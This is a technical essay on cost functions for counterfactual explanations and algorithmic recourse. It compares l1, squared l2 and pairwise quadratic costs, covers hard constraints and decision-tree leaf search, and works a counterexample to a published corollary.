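# Designing cost functions for counterfactual explanations: single-feature, pairwise and combined costs

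## What a cost function does in a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input, changed at low cost to get a different, desired decision from a model. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the bank tells her that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) is the source of this example and proposes such statements as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's inner workings. The applicant learns something about why the bank refused her, may find grounds to contest the refusal, and sees what she could change before applying again. Researchers call the explanation recourse when it is given to her as something to carry out.

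Raising income to £45,000 is rarely the only change that would get a loan approved. Asking for a smaller loan might also work, as might a smaller rise in income together with paying off a debt. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a counterfactual as the "closest" alternative input with a different outcome, and notes that methods differ in how they formalise closeness. A cost function formalises it by giving every possible change a number, and the explanation is the change with the lowest number among those that would alter the outcome. Two banks with identical models and identical applicants can therefore give different advice if their cost functions differ.

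### The constrained problem

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, write the search as an optimisation problem. Let x̄ be the source instance, the input as it stands, and let x be a candidate replacement. Let f be the model and y the class that the person wants. The problem is then:

minimise E(x; x̄) over x, subject to f(x) = y and to any further constraints on x.

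E is the cost function. The further constraints are equalities and inequalities that keep x reasonable, such as requiring that a salary not be negative. It is often easier to work with the feature change δ = x − x̄, whose entry δ_d is the change to feature d.

The mathematics does not determine what E means. As Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out, the same problem also describes an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a classifier. The attacker wants a small change because it is hard to detect, while the loan applicant wants one because changing her circumstances takes effort. A cost function that suits the attacker may therefore not suit the applicant.

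A toy problem with two features shows how much the answer depends on E. Suppose that an applicant's score must rise by 6 points, that each unit of feature 1 adds 3 points, and that each unit of feature 2 adds 2. The change must satisfy

3δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 6.

Overshooting would also win approval, but it would add unnecessary cost whenever cost grows with the change. Raising only feature 1 by 2 works, and so does raising only feature 2 by 3, or raising feature 1 by 1 and feature 2 by 1.5. Raising feature 1 by 4 while lowering feature 2 by 3 also works, since 12 − 6 = 6. The solutions form a line, and the model gives them all the same score. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states more generally that infinitely many counterfactuals may exist and that a cost function expresses which ones are preferable.

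The lowest-cost solution is (0, 3) if only changes to feature 1 have a cost, and (2, 0) if only changes to feature 2 do, with a total cost of zero in both cases. If changes to both features have a cost, the solution can be either of these points or one between them, depending on the norm and the weights.

### The penalised form

Wachter and colleagues set the problem up differently. They move the demand for the wanted decision out of the constraints and into the objective, the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

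minimise λ(f(x) − y)² + E(x; x̄) over x.

Here f(x) is a numerical score, y is the target score, and λ is the positive weight on the penalty for missing the target. The method solves for x, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y.

A reduced version of the toy problem shows why "close enough" matters. Feature 2 is fixed, and changing feature 1 by δ₁ has cost |δ₁|. The constrained problem has the solution δ₁ = 2. The penalised problem minimises λ(3δ₁ − 6)² + |δ₁|, and setting the derivative to zero gives δ₁ = 2 − 1/(18λ) whenever λ is above 1/36. With λ = 1 the score rises by 5.83 points, so an applicant who followed the advice exactly would be refused again. With λ = 100 it rises by 5.998, and no finite λ gives the full 6. Below λ = 1/36 the solution is δ₁ = 0, which leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

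The shape of the penalty also matters. *ACE* (2025), a method for finding counterfactuals with few queries to the model, penalises the absolute size of the miss and uses a sequence of λ values that grows without limit. In the reduced toy problem, an absolute penalty gives exactly δ₁ = 2 once λ exceeds 1/3.

Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, later moved away from the penalised form. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, Russell (2019) objects that a tight tolerance requires a large λ, which turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, where optimisers become unstable. He keeps the constraint explicit and uses an integer programming solver, which he can do because his classifiers are linear. The case for the penalty is mostly practical. In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, Kinjo (2026) argues that a fixed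 λ is popular because the constrained problem is hard to solve, an exact constraint may have no solution when the model is nonlinear or its predictions are noisy, and λ can naturally be read as a trade-off. For recourse, where a near miss is still a refusal, the constraint seems closer to what the person wants. The penalty is a reasonable way to approximate it when no exact solver exists for the model.

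Both forms remain in use. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes the constrained form as still very popular and gradient methods for the penalised form as extremely popular. When comparing papers, it helps to check which term λ multiplies. Wachter and colleagues apply it to the penalty for missing the target decision, so a large λ gives more weight to reaching that decision. Artelt and colleagues apply it to the cost, as does *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), so a large λ in those papers gives more weight to keeping the change small.

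Solving the constrained problem exactly also has a drawback, because the solution usually lies on the boundary of the target region, where a tiny disturbance can make it invalid. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada remark that barely passing may be good enough for a loan. When it is not, they move the boundary inward by a margin ε. In the toy problem, the required rise would then be 6 + ε.

### What a cost function must satisfy

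Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada require very little of a cost function. Changing nothing must have zero cost, E(x̄; x̄) = 0, and any change must have a positive cost, E(x; x̄) > 0, or possibly just a nonnegative one, E(x; x̄) ≥ 0. The weaker condition allows some changes to have zero cost, as the two asymmetric costs in the toy problem do.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) also assigns zero cost to taking no action, and requires that a larger action never cost less than a smaller one. This requirement excludes any cost function under which making a second change lowers the total cost, which can happen when costs are defined on pairs of features.

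Neither set of conditions requires E to be the same in both directions, as an ordinary distance must be. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, observe that spending money is easier than saving it, so moving from one financial position to another need not take the same effort as moving back. They also distinguish the distance between two inputs from the cost of the actions that lead from one to the other, since acting on one feature may change others. Distance and cost can be used interchangeably when changing one feature does not affect the rest, which most of the literature assumes.

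In practice most cost functions start from a norm, a measure of the size of δ. Take the change (1, 1.5) from the toy problem:

- l0 counts the changed features, which gives 2. (Strictly speaking l0 is not a norm, though everyone files it with them.)
- l1 adds up the absolute changes, which gives 2.5.
- l2 is the Euclidean length of the change, √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.80. Many authors use its square, here 3.25.
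- l∞ is the largest single change, 1.5.

Artelt and colleagues report that many toolboxes use a norm from this family by default, but they warn that the right cost depends heavily on the domain.

How hard the search is depends on whether the cost and the constraints can be split by feature. A cost is separable if it is a sum of singleton costs, each of which depends on the change in one feature alone. With a separable cost, raising an applicant's income adds the same amount to the total whether or not the applicant also moves house. If every constraint also concerns a single feature, the whole problem splits into one small problem per feature. The toy constraint involves both features, so the toy problem does not split even when its cost is separable.

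A cost is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl but not an egg box. With a convex cost and linear constraints, an optimiser that finds no improvement nearby has found the best answer overall. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that standard solvers are very fast if the cost is also linear or quadratic. The l1 and l2 costs are convex, but l0 is not. A convex cost alone doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will find the best answer, because the model's target region may have an awkward shape. For decision trees, which divide the inputs into simple regions, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada solve this problem by finding the lowest-cost point in each region of the wanted class and choosing the best of those. Wachter and colleagues used a neural network, so they restarted their search from different random points and kept the best result.

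### Categories as numbers

Subtracting x̄ from x makes sense for an income but not for an occupation. The common remedy is one-hot coding, which replaces a variable that has C categories with C binary variables, exactly one of which is 1. If housing can be "renting", "owning" or "with family", a tenant is coded as (1, 0, 0) and an owner as (0, 1, 0). A tenant who becomes an owner changes two entries by 1 each, which gives an l1 cost of 2. Moving in with family has the same cost. An unweighted norm thus treats every switch of category as equally hard.

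The optimiser also has to return values that the coding allows. In Wachter and colleagues' data on law students, race was a single variable coded 0 for white and 1 for black, but their first search returned values of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that rounding after the search instead can give a counterfactual far from the optimum, and that the rounded input may not even get the wanted class.

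Some variables are part numeric and part categorical. Russell discusses a credit dataset in which "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a special code such as −7 or −8, each with its own meaning. A norm applied to the raw values would assign the same cost to a change from −7 to −8 as to a change of one month, although the two changes are unrelated.

### Costs and hard constraints

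A cost penalizes a change, while a hard constraint forbids it. Race needs a hard constraint because no amount of effort can change it. Age needs both. The constraint x_age ≥ x̄_age stops the explanation from making anyone younger, and a cost can reflect the burden of waiting to get older. The applicant may also add her own constraints, for example that she will not change her marital status to get a loan.

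An immutable feature needs a hard constraint, because a very high cost does not always stop the optimiser from changing it. Suppose that feature 1 of the toy problem is immutable, and that an analyst gives it a cost of 10 per unit and feature 2 a cost of 1 per unit. The lowest-cost solution is (0, 3), which correctly leaves feature 1 unchanged. But if feature 2 can rise by at most 2, it supplies only 4 points. The optimiser then gets the other 2 by raising feature 1 by two thirds, and the applicant receives advice that she cannot follow. With a hard constraint the problem has no solution, which is the correct finding. Ustun and colleagues treat such a result as a certificate that the person has no recourse under the model.

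Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show the effect of constraints on census data, using a tree that predicts whether someone earns above $50,000. Their source instance is a 25-year-old Black man whom the tree places below that threshold. With an l2 cost and no constraints, the lowest-cost counterfactual changes his race, his native country (to Peru) and his capital losses. With race, sex and native country fixed, it changes his education, marital status and weekly hours. With education, marital status and relationship also fixed, it has him join the armed forces, with small changes to his capital gains and losses. The cost function was the same each time, so much of what makes a recommendation sensible came from the constraints.

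Freezing race is right for recourse, and *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* requires that immutable demographic traits stay unchanged. But freezing race also removes some information about whether the decision depended on it. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual which changes someone's race is evidence of such dependence, and in the law school data their corrected search changed the race of the black students to white. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Someone auditing a model for discrimination therefore has a reason to let the search change features that an adviser on recourse should freeze.

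### Three meanings of "pairwise"

The word "pairwise" has three meanings in this literature. One is a pairwise cost, a term q_de δ_d δ_e that depends on the changes in features d and e together. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada call this a "pair of features' cost" and contrast it with the "singleton" cost of changing one feature.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use pairwise distances between the categories of a single variable, such as occupation. They infer these distances from the data or from the model's predictions, then place the categories along a line so that an optimiser can move between them. These distances refine a singleton cost because they involve only one feature.

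Finally, a pairwise comparison is a survey question. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, argue that people struggle to say how many times easier it is to change their address than their income, but can easily say which of the two is easier. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asks participants which of two recourses they would rather carry out. Both papers turn the answers into one cost for each feature, so a cost function built from pairwise comparisons may contain no pairwise costs.

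## One feature at a time: weighted l1 and l2 costs

The simplest separable costs are weighted versions of the l1 norm and the squared l2 norm. The weighted l1 cost is

E₁(δ) = Σ c_d|δ_d|,

and the weighted squared l2 cost is

E₂(δ) = Σ q_dd δ_d².

All the weights are positive. Under l1, c_d is the price of each unit of change in feature d. Under squared l2, q_dd is the price of the first unit, and a change of two units costs four times as much as a change of one. (The double index comes from costs on pairs of features, where these weights sit on the diagonal of a matrix.)

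A feature's weight depends on its units. If an analyst starts recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, every change in income becomes 1,000 times larger as a number. To keep the costs the same, the analyst must divide c_d by 1,000 and q_dd by a million. Weighting a feature therefore has the same effect as rescaling it, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) handle weights this way in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*. For example, doubling the values of feature 1 has the same effect as setting c₁ = 2 under l1, or q₁₁ = 4 under squared l2.

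### Meeting a linear condition at the lowest cost

Many models compute a score by adding up the features with fixed coefficients, then compare it with a threshold. If each unit of feature d adds a_d points and the score must rise by b points, the change δ must satisfy aᵀδ = b. In the toy problem, a = (3, 2) and b = 6.

Under l1, one unit of cost buys a change of 1/c_d in feature d, which moves the score by |a_d|/c_d points. Let r be the largest of these ratios. No unit of cost can buy more than r points, so b points cost at least b/r. In symbols,

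b = Σ a_d δ_d ≤ Σ (|a_d|/c_d) · c_d|δ_d| ≤ r E₁(δ).

Changing only the feature with the largest ratio, by b/a_d, costs exactly b/r, so this change minimises the cost. If several features tie for the largest ratio, any split of the change among them costs the same, as long as each moves in the direction that raises the score.

Squared l2 leads to a different kind of answer. At the minimum, one more point of score must cost the same whichever feature supplies it. Otherwise, moving a little of the change from a dearer feature to a cheaper one would lower the total. One more unit of feature d costs 2q_dd δ_d, so one more point costs 2q_dd δ_d/a_d. Setting this equal to a constant μ for every feature gives δ_d = μa_d/(2q_dd), and the condition aᵀδ = b then fixes μ. The result is

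δ_d = b(a_d/q_dd) / Σ_e(a_e²/q_ee).

Every feature with a nonzero coefficient changes, in proportion to a_d/q_dd.

In the toy problem with equal weights, the l1 ratios are 3 and 2, so only feature 1 changes and the answer is (2, 0). Under squared l2, the denominator is 9 + 4 = 13, and the answer is (18/13, 12/13), or about (1.38, 0.92). If feature 1 is harder to change, with c = (2, 1), the l1 ratios become 1.5 and 2, and the answer becomes (0, 3). With the equivalent l2 weights, q = (4, 1), the answer is (0.72, 1.92).

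Errors in the weights also affect the two answers differently. With c₂ = 1, the l1 answer is (2, 0) for every c₁ below 1.5 and (0, 3) for every c₁ above it. At exactly 1.5, all the points between those two cost the same. A misjudged weight therefore doesn't change the advice unless it crosses the threshold, where the advice changes completely. With q₂₂ = 1, the l2 answer has δ₁ = 18/(9 + 4q₁₁), which falls smoothly as q₁₁ rises and is still 0.04 when q₁₁ is 100, so even a small error in the weights shifts the l2 advice a little.

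With two features, the changes that have a given l1 cost form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As the cost grows, the diamond expands until it touches the line of solutions, normally at a corner, where only one feature has changed. The changes that have a given squared l2 cost form an ellipse, which has no corners and touches a slanted line where both features have changed.

Adding conditions can make an l1 answer less sparse. If feature 1 of the toy problem can rise by at most 1.5, the equal-weight l1 answer becomes (1.5, 0.75), because feature 2 has to supply the remaining 1.5 points. When the conditions are linear, some l1 minimiser changes no more features than there are binding conditions (those that hold with no slack). There are usually far fewer binding conditions than features. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say, loosely but fairly, that l1 encourages few changes, while l2 typically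 changes every feature.

Their census example seems to conflict with this, because l2 changed only three or four features at a time. One reason is that most features in the census data are categorical. A person cannot change occupation by a small amount, so l2 cannot spread the change as thinly as in the toy problem.

The argument for squared l2 is often that it makes counterfactuals fast to compute. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, study the penalised problem for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With an unweighted squared l2 cost, the best counterfactual lies on the line through x̄ in the direction of the model's coefficients. The search over all the features therefore reduces to solving one equation in one unknown, which takes microseconds to milliseconds for 1,000 to 100,000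 features. One of their datasets describes news stories by 47,236 word-frequency features. A squared l2 counterfactual would change every feature with a nonzero coefficient, making it useless as advice.

They add that they know of no similarly efficient solution for other norms. For logistic regression without further constraints, however, the l1 problem also has an efficient solution, by the argument above. Reaching a target probability is a linear condition on δ, so it is enough to compare the ratios |a_d|/c_d and change the feature with the largest ratio. Speed is a better reason to choose squared l2 when there are many classes or the model is not linear.

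### What each norm assumes about effort

Under l1, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one further unit of change, is constant. If an applicant can win approval by working longer hours, the tenth extra hour per week costs her as much as the first. Under squared l2, the marginal cost rises in proportion to the change already made. With q_dd = 1, the first extra hour costs 1, the second 3 and the tenth 19.

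Rising marginal cost seems right for working hours, since each extra hour comes out of a shrinking supply of free time. Constant marginal cost may suit repaying a debt out of ample savings. But squared l2 gives very small changes almost no cost (0.01 for a change of 0.1), so the lowest-cost counterfactual always changes every feature that helps, at least a little. Real actions often have a start-up cost, such as the effort of enrolling on a course or finding a new flat, which neither norm includes.

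The toy problem illustrates how much the wrong cost function can raise the applicant's cost. Suppose her true cost is squared l2 with equal weights, but the bank uses l1 and recommends (2, 0). Her cost is then 4, which is 44% more than the 2.77 of the best change. If her true cost is l1 and the bank recommends the squared l2 answer, her cost is 2.31 instead of 2, or 15% more. The first error can grow with the number of features. With ten equally effective features that add one point per unit, a rise of 10 points has a squared l2 cost of 10 if all ten features share it equally and 100 if one feature supplies it all. Both plans have an l1 cost of 10.

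An analyst can also choose a cost between l1 and squared l2. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, observe that their l1 formulation extends to any convex cost made of straight segments. For example, the first five extra hours might cost 1 each, and every hour after that 3. Such a cost penalizes large changes more per unit, as squared l2 does, but without bringing the cost of small changes close to zero.

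### Searching a decision tree leaf by leaf

In a decision tree, an input starts at the root, each test sends it left or right, and the leaf it reaches gives its class. In an axis-aligned tree, each test compares one feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so the inputs form a polytope, a shape whose flat sides can be at any angle.

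The class changes abruptly from one region to the next, so there is no slope for an optimiser to follow. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada avoid this by searching each region separately. Inside one leaf the class is fixed, and the only constraints are the tests on the path from the root and any constraints the user adds. The lowest-cost point over all the leaves of the wanted class is the exact solution, because every input that gets that class lies in one of those leaves.

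For an axis-aligned tree, the problem within a leaf hardly needs an optimiser. Suppose that the leaf requires feature d to lie between l_d and u_d. The best value is

x_d = median(x̄_d, l_d, u_d).

If a leaf accepts incomes between £35,000 and £50,000, an applicant with £30,000 should move to £35,000, the middle value of the two bounds and the current income. An applicant who already has £40,000 should stay there. This rule holds for every separable cost whose parts are convex, nonnegative and zero at x̄_d, as long as each constraint involves only one feature.

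The median rule depends on neither the weights nor the norm. Both l1 and squared l2 change exactly the features whose current values fall outside the box, and by the same amounts. So although l1 answers are much sparser than l2 answers for a linear model, the two are identical within a leaf.

In an oblique tree, a test may involve many features at once, so the problem within a leaf no longer splits by feature. With a squared l2 cost, it is a quadratic program, a standard problem with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. The l1 cost is not linear because it contains |δ_d|, but the problem can be rewritten as a linear program by adding a variable t_d for each feature, with the conditions −t_d ≤ δ_d ≤ t_d, and minimising Σ c_d t_d. At the minimum, t_d equals |δ_d|. Categorical features add variables that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem harder in theory, though usually manageable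 at this size.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested the method on six datasets with both kinds of tree. They randomly drew 20 test instances from each class, chose a different target class, and ran the search with no constraints, some constraints and more constraints. The mean costs without constraints were as follows.

| Dataset | Oblique tree, squared l2 | Oblique tree, l1 | Axis-aligned tree, squared l2 | Axis-aligned tree, l1 |
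|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.63 | 2.85 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Adult (census) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Breast cancer | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.000017 | 0.003 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| Credit | 3.97 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

Squared l2 and l1 figures are on different scales, so comparing them within a row doesn't show which norm is better. Comparisons with other search methods are more useful. For the oblique trees, the alternative to the exact method was to pick the nearest existing record that the tree puts in the target class. On MNIST, that record lay at a mean squared distance of 53.5, against 0.63 for the exact method. The exact method searches a larger set, so it had to do at least as well, but the size of the gap is informative. With the heaviest constraints, the record search found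 no valid counterfactual on MNIST, Letter or Credit.

For the axis-aligned trees, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared the exact method with Feature Tweaking, an earlier algorithm that its inventors had described as optimal for a single tree. Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals were valid for only 28% of the Adult instances and 22% of the Credit instances. These failures may come partly from rounding, since the algorithm handles only continuous features and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada had to round its answers to get valid categories. On the other four datasets, which are a fairer test, it always reached the target class, but at a mean squared distance between about 3 and 300 times the minimum, which refutes the claim of optimality. The exact method took less than a second per instance in every setting.

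### Where the choice of norm changes the leaf

The median rule does not depend on the norm, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada conclude in their Corollary 3.4 that the whole solution doesn't either. They consider the cost λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂‖δ‖₂², with nonnegative coefficients and no separate weights on the features, and state that when every constraint involves a single feature, the solution is the same for all values of λ₁ and λ₂. If this held, l1, squared l2 and their sum would always give the same counterfactual on an axis-aligned tree.

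This is true within a leaf but can fail between leaves. Take an applicant at (0, 0) and a tree with three tests:

- The root asks whether x₁ ≥ 1.5. If so, the tree approves the loan.
- If not, a second test asks whether x₁ ≥ 1. If not, the tree refuses.
- If x₁ passes the second test, a third asks whether x₂ ≥ 1. The tree approves if so and refuses if not.

The tree refuses the applicant, and two of its leaves approve. By the median rule, the nearest point in the first approving leaf is (1.5, 0), and the nearest in the second is (1, 1). Their costs are:

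| Counterfactual | l1 | Squared l2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best advice under l1 is to raise feature 1 by 1.5 and leave feature 2 alone, while under squared l2 it is to raise both features by 1. When the two costs are added with weights λ₁ on l1 and λ₂ on squared l2, the change (1, 1) has a lower cost than (1.5, 0) whenever λ₂ is more than twice λ₁. This example meets all the conditions of the corollary, which is therefore false as stated.

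The mistake is in the last step, "picking the best leaf". The nearest point in each leaf does not depend on the norm, but its cost does. Because the algorithm compares leaves by cost, changing the norm can change which leaf is best. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada come close to saying this when they warn, immediately after the corollary, that giving each feature its own weight can change the best leaf.

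The corollary holds in some common cases. If the tree has only one leaf of the wanted class, the best answer lies in that leaf under both norms. If there are several, and the nearest point in one leaf changes no feature by more than the nearest points in the other leaves of that class do, it is a best answer under both norms. The two costs are also equal when every change is 0 or 1 in size, because squaring doesn't alter 0 or 1. This probably explains why the l1 and squared l2 figures for the axis-aligned trees are identical on Adult and Credit, where many features are categorical. The experiments don't test the corollary on the other datasets, because the tables give the minimum cost under each norm but not the counterfactual that achieved it.

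Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada have not published a corrected version. The preprint has a single version, dated 1 March 2021, and the May 2021 proceedings version repeats the corollary unchanged. Their later chapter, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations for Classification and Regression Trees*, restates the median rule but omits the corollary. Their 2023 method for forests (models that combine many trees) measures the distance from x̄ to each box, using one formula for l1 and another for squared l2, and then takes the nearest box. This method gives the right answer for the small tree above under both norms.

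The exact algorithm of 2021 is also sound, provided that it compares the leaves using the cost the user chose. A result found under l1 may not hold under squared l2.

### Weights that depend on direction

Both costs so far charge the same for a rise as for an equal fall. Yet, as Karimi and colleagues observed, spending money is easier than saving it. Parmentier and Vidal give each numerical feature two weights, c_d⁻ for decreases and c_d⁺ for increases. The l1 version is

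E(δ) = Σ [c_d⁻ max(−δ_d, 0) + c_d⁺ max(δ_d, 0)],

and the squared l2 version replaces each maximum by its square. Both are still separable and convex, so the median rule continues to hold within a leaf.

For a linear model, the second weight makes little difference. If a rise in feature d helps the applicant, a fall hurts her, so with positive weights the minimum-cost change never includes a fall in d. The formulas for the two minimisers stay the same, except that the weight for the helpful direction replaces c_d or q_dd.

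If either raising or lowering a feature can lead to approval, weighting the two directions differently can change which move is recommended. Suppose an applicant works 40 hours a week, and the tree has one approval leaf for 45 hours or more and another for 36 or fewer. With equal weights, cutting 4 hours has a lower cost than adding 5. But suppose she would lose pay she needs, so each hour cut has a cost of 2 and each hour added a cost of 1. The costs are then 8 and 5, and the recommendation changes to adding 5 hours.

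Parmentier and Vidal treat categories similarly, with a separate cost for each category that a person might move to. For a tenant, buying a home can then cost more than moving in with family, whereas an unweighted norm on one-hot codes gives both moves the same cost. They also allow negative costs for states that seem more desirable than the present one. This violates the requirement that no change cost less than staying put, and the search may return a move to such a category even when the move does nothing to alter the decision.

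Their experiments used random weights between 0.5 and 2, so they tested how quickly a solver finds counterfactuals under asymmetric weights, not whether the weights describe anyone's effort. On eight datasets with up to 57 features, they trained forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of five and searched for exact counterfactuals for 20 instances per dataset. The solver typically needed a few seconds at most, and the l1 and l2 variants ran slightly faster than l0.

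Published results differ on how far such exact searches scale. In further tests with equal l1 weights, Parmentier and Vidal report that even their hardest cases, including forests of 500 trees, finished within two minutes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran the same method on nine forests, and on six of them it gave no answer within 500 seconds under either norm. Tree depth probably explains much of the difference. Parmentier and Vidal limited trees to a depth of eight tests, whereas the trees in those six forests were fully grown, with average depths above 20.

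Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada propose instead searching only the regions that contain at least one data point. For axis-aligned trees, this took about a second or less even on their largest forests, but the answers are approximate. On the breast cancer data, the counterfactuals it found were about twice as far from the source instance as the exact ones, under both norms. An error of that size can easily outweigh the 15% or 44% penalty from using the wrong norm in the toy problem, so for a large forest the quality of the search may matter more than the choice between l1 and l2.

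## Costs on pairs of features

A separable cost prices each feature's change without regard to the others, which is wrong whenever one change makes another easier or harder. An applicant who has already added ten hours to her working week will find it harder to fit in an evening course. The quadratic cost of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada can represent such effects:

E(δ) = δᵀQδ = Σ_d Σ_e q_de δ_d δ_e.

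Q is a symmetric matrix, the cost matrix. Its diagonal holds the singleton costs q_dd δ_d², which on their own make up the weighted squared l2 cost. The other entries give the pairwise costs q_de δ_d δ_e. The sum runs over both orders of d and e, so it counts each pair twice. With two features,

E = q₁₁δ₁² + 2q₁₂δ₁δ₂ + q₂₂δ₂².

An analyst who wants the pair to add 1 to the cost when both features rise by 1 must therefore set q₁₂ to 0.5.

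A negative q₁₂ lowers the cost of moving both features in the same direction and raises the cost of moving them in opposite directions, and a positive q₁₂ does the reverse. For working hours and course hours, a positive value seems right, since extra hours of each would take up the same evenings, while cutting working hours makes room for the course. But the pairwise cost depends only on the product δ₁δ₂, so two decreases add as much cost as two increases of the same size. An applicant who cuts both her working hours and her course hours would therefore incur an added cost, even though she gains free time. The quadratic cost is always the same for δ and −δ, so it cannot express the direction-dependent weights of Parmentier and Vidal.

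### How large a pairwise cost can be

A negative pairwise term can outweigh the singleton costs and make the total negative. To see when this happens, suppose q₁₁ is positive and complete the square:

E = q₁₁(δ₁ + (q₁₂/q₁₁)δ₂)² + (q₂₂ − q₁₂²/q₁₁)δ₂².

The first bracket can be zero for any δ₂, so E is never negative exactly when the second coefficient is at least zero, which means

q₁₁q₂₂ ≥ q₁₂².

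A matrix Q is positive semidefinite if δᵀQδ is never negative. If the cost is positive for every nonzero change, Q is positive definite and the inequality above is strict.

Suppose an analyst breaks the condition by setting q₁₁ = q₂₂ = 1 and q₁₂ = 2. In the toy problem, where 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ must equal 6, the change (4, −3) then costs 16 + 9 − 48 = −23. The change (22, −30) also satisfies this equation and costs −1,256. No change has the lowest cost, because a more extreme change of the same kind always costs less. If the features have upper and lower limits, an optimiser will stop at one of them, and the result may look like ordinary advice.

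With more than two features, the cost can be negative even if every pair passes the check. For example, a matrix for three features might have 1 on the diagonal and −0.6 everywhere else. Every pair passes, since 1 ≥ 0.36, but raising all three features by 1 costs 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. The analyst therefore has to check the whole matrix or build the cost as a sum of squares, which can never be negative.

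### The best change under a linear condition

Take again the condition aᵀδ = b, under which the score must rise by b points. One more point must still cost the same whichever feature supplies it, but one more unit of feature d now costs 2(Qδ)_d, which depends on the changes in the other features too. The vector Qδ must therefore be a multiple of a, so δ is a multiple of Q⁻¹a, and the condition aᵀδ = b fixes the multiple:

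δ = bQ⁻¹a / (aᵀQ⁻¹a).

The cost of this change is b²/(aᵀQ⁻¹a). Both formulas need a positive definite Q, since otherwise Q may have no inverse. With 1 on the diagonal, the toy problem has these solutions:

| q₁₂ | Best change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1.26, 1.11) | 1.42 |
| 0 | (1.38, 0.92) | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | (1.71, 0.43) | 3.86 |
| 0.8 | (2.47, −0.71) | 3.81 |

A negative pairwise cost evens out the two changes, and a positive one concentrates the change in feature 1, which adds more points per unit. In the last row, the advice is to lower feature 2, which loses 1.4 points that feature 1 has to make up. This happens whenever q₁₂ exceeds 2/3, which is well within the range that keeps Q positive definite. Such a cost breaks the rule of Ustun and colleagues that a larger action should never cost less than a smaller one. Advising an applicant to drop a course and work longer hours may be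 sensible, but if feature 2 were savings, it would not be sensible to advise getting rid of some. A hard constraint δ₂ ≥ 0 prevents this and changes the answer to (2, 0).

With pairwise costs, the median rule for axis-aligned trees may also no longer give the lowest-cost solution. Suppose a leaf requires feature 1 to rise by at least 1, and the current value of feature 2 already meets the leaf's constraints. With q₁₂ = −0.5, the median rule changes the features by (1, 0) at a cost of 1, but changing them by (1, 0.5) costs only 0.75. The problem within each leaf becomes a quadratic program, as it already is for oblique trees.

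For logistic regression, the one-equation solution of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada extends to any positive definite Q if the search follows the direction Q⁻¹a instead of a. This adds little work, since the only new step is solving one system of linear equations to find Q⁻¹a.

### A cost for neighbouring pixels

Images are where pairwise costs have the clearest use. A change to one isolated pixel looks like noise, while a change to a patch of pixels can look like part of a pen stroke. A cost that favours patches is

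E(δ) = Σ_d δ_d² + μ Σ (δ_d − δ_e)²,

where the second sum runs once over each pair of neighbouring pixels and μ ≥ 0 sets how much differences between neighbours matter. In matrix form Q = I + μL. The matrix L, known as the graph Laplacian, has each pixel's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each neighbouring pair. The pairwise costs are therefore negative, and because E is a sum of squares, Q is positive definite for every μ.

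Take three pixels in a row with μ = 1, and suppose that the model needs the middle one to rise by 1. The cost matrix is

Q = [2, −1, 0; −1, 3, −1; 0, −1, 2],

with semicolons between the rows. Here a = (0, 1, 0) and b = 1. The middle column of Q⁻¹ is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so the formula gives δ = (0.5, 1, 0.5). The squared changes add up to 1.5 and the squared differences to 0.5, for a total cost of 2. Changing the middle pixel alone costs 3, because it differs by 1 from each neighbour. Raising all three pixels by 1 also costs 3, with no differences but a larger total change.

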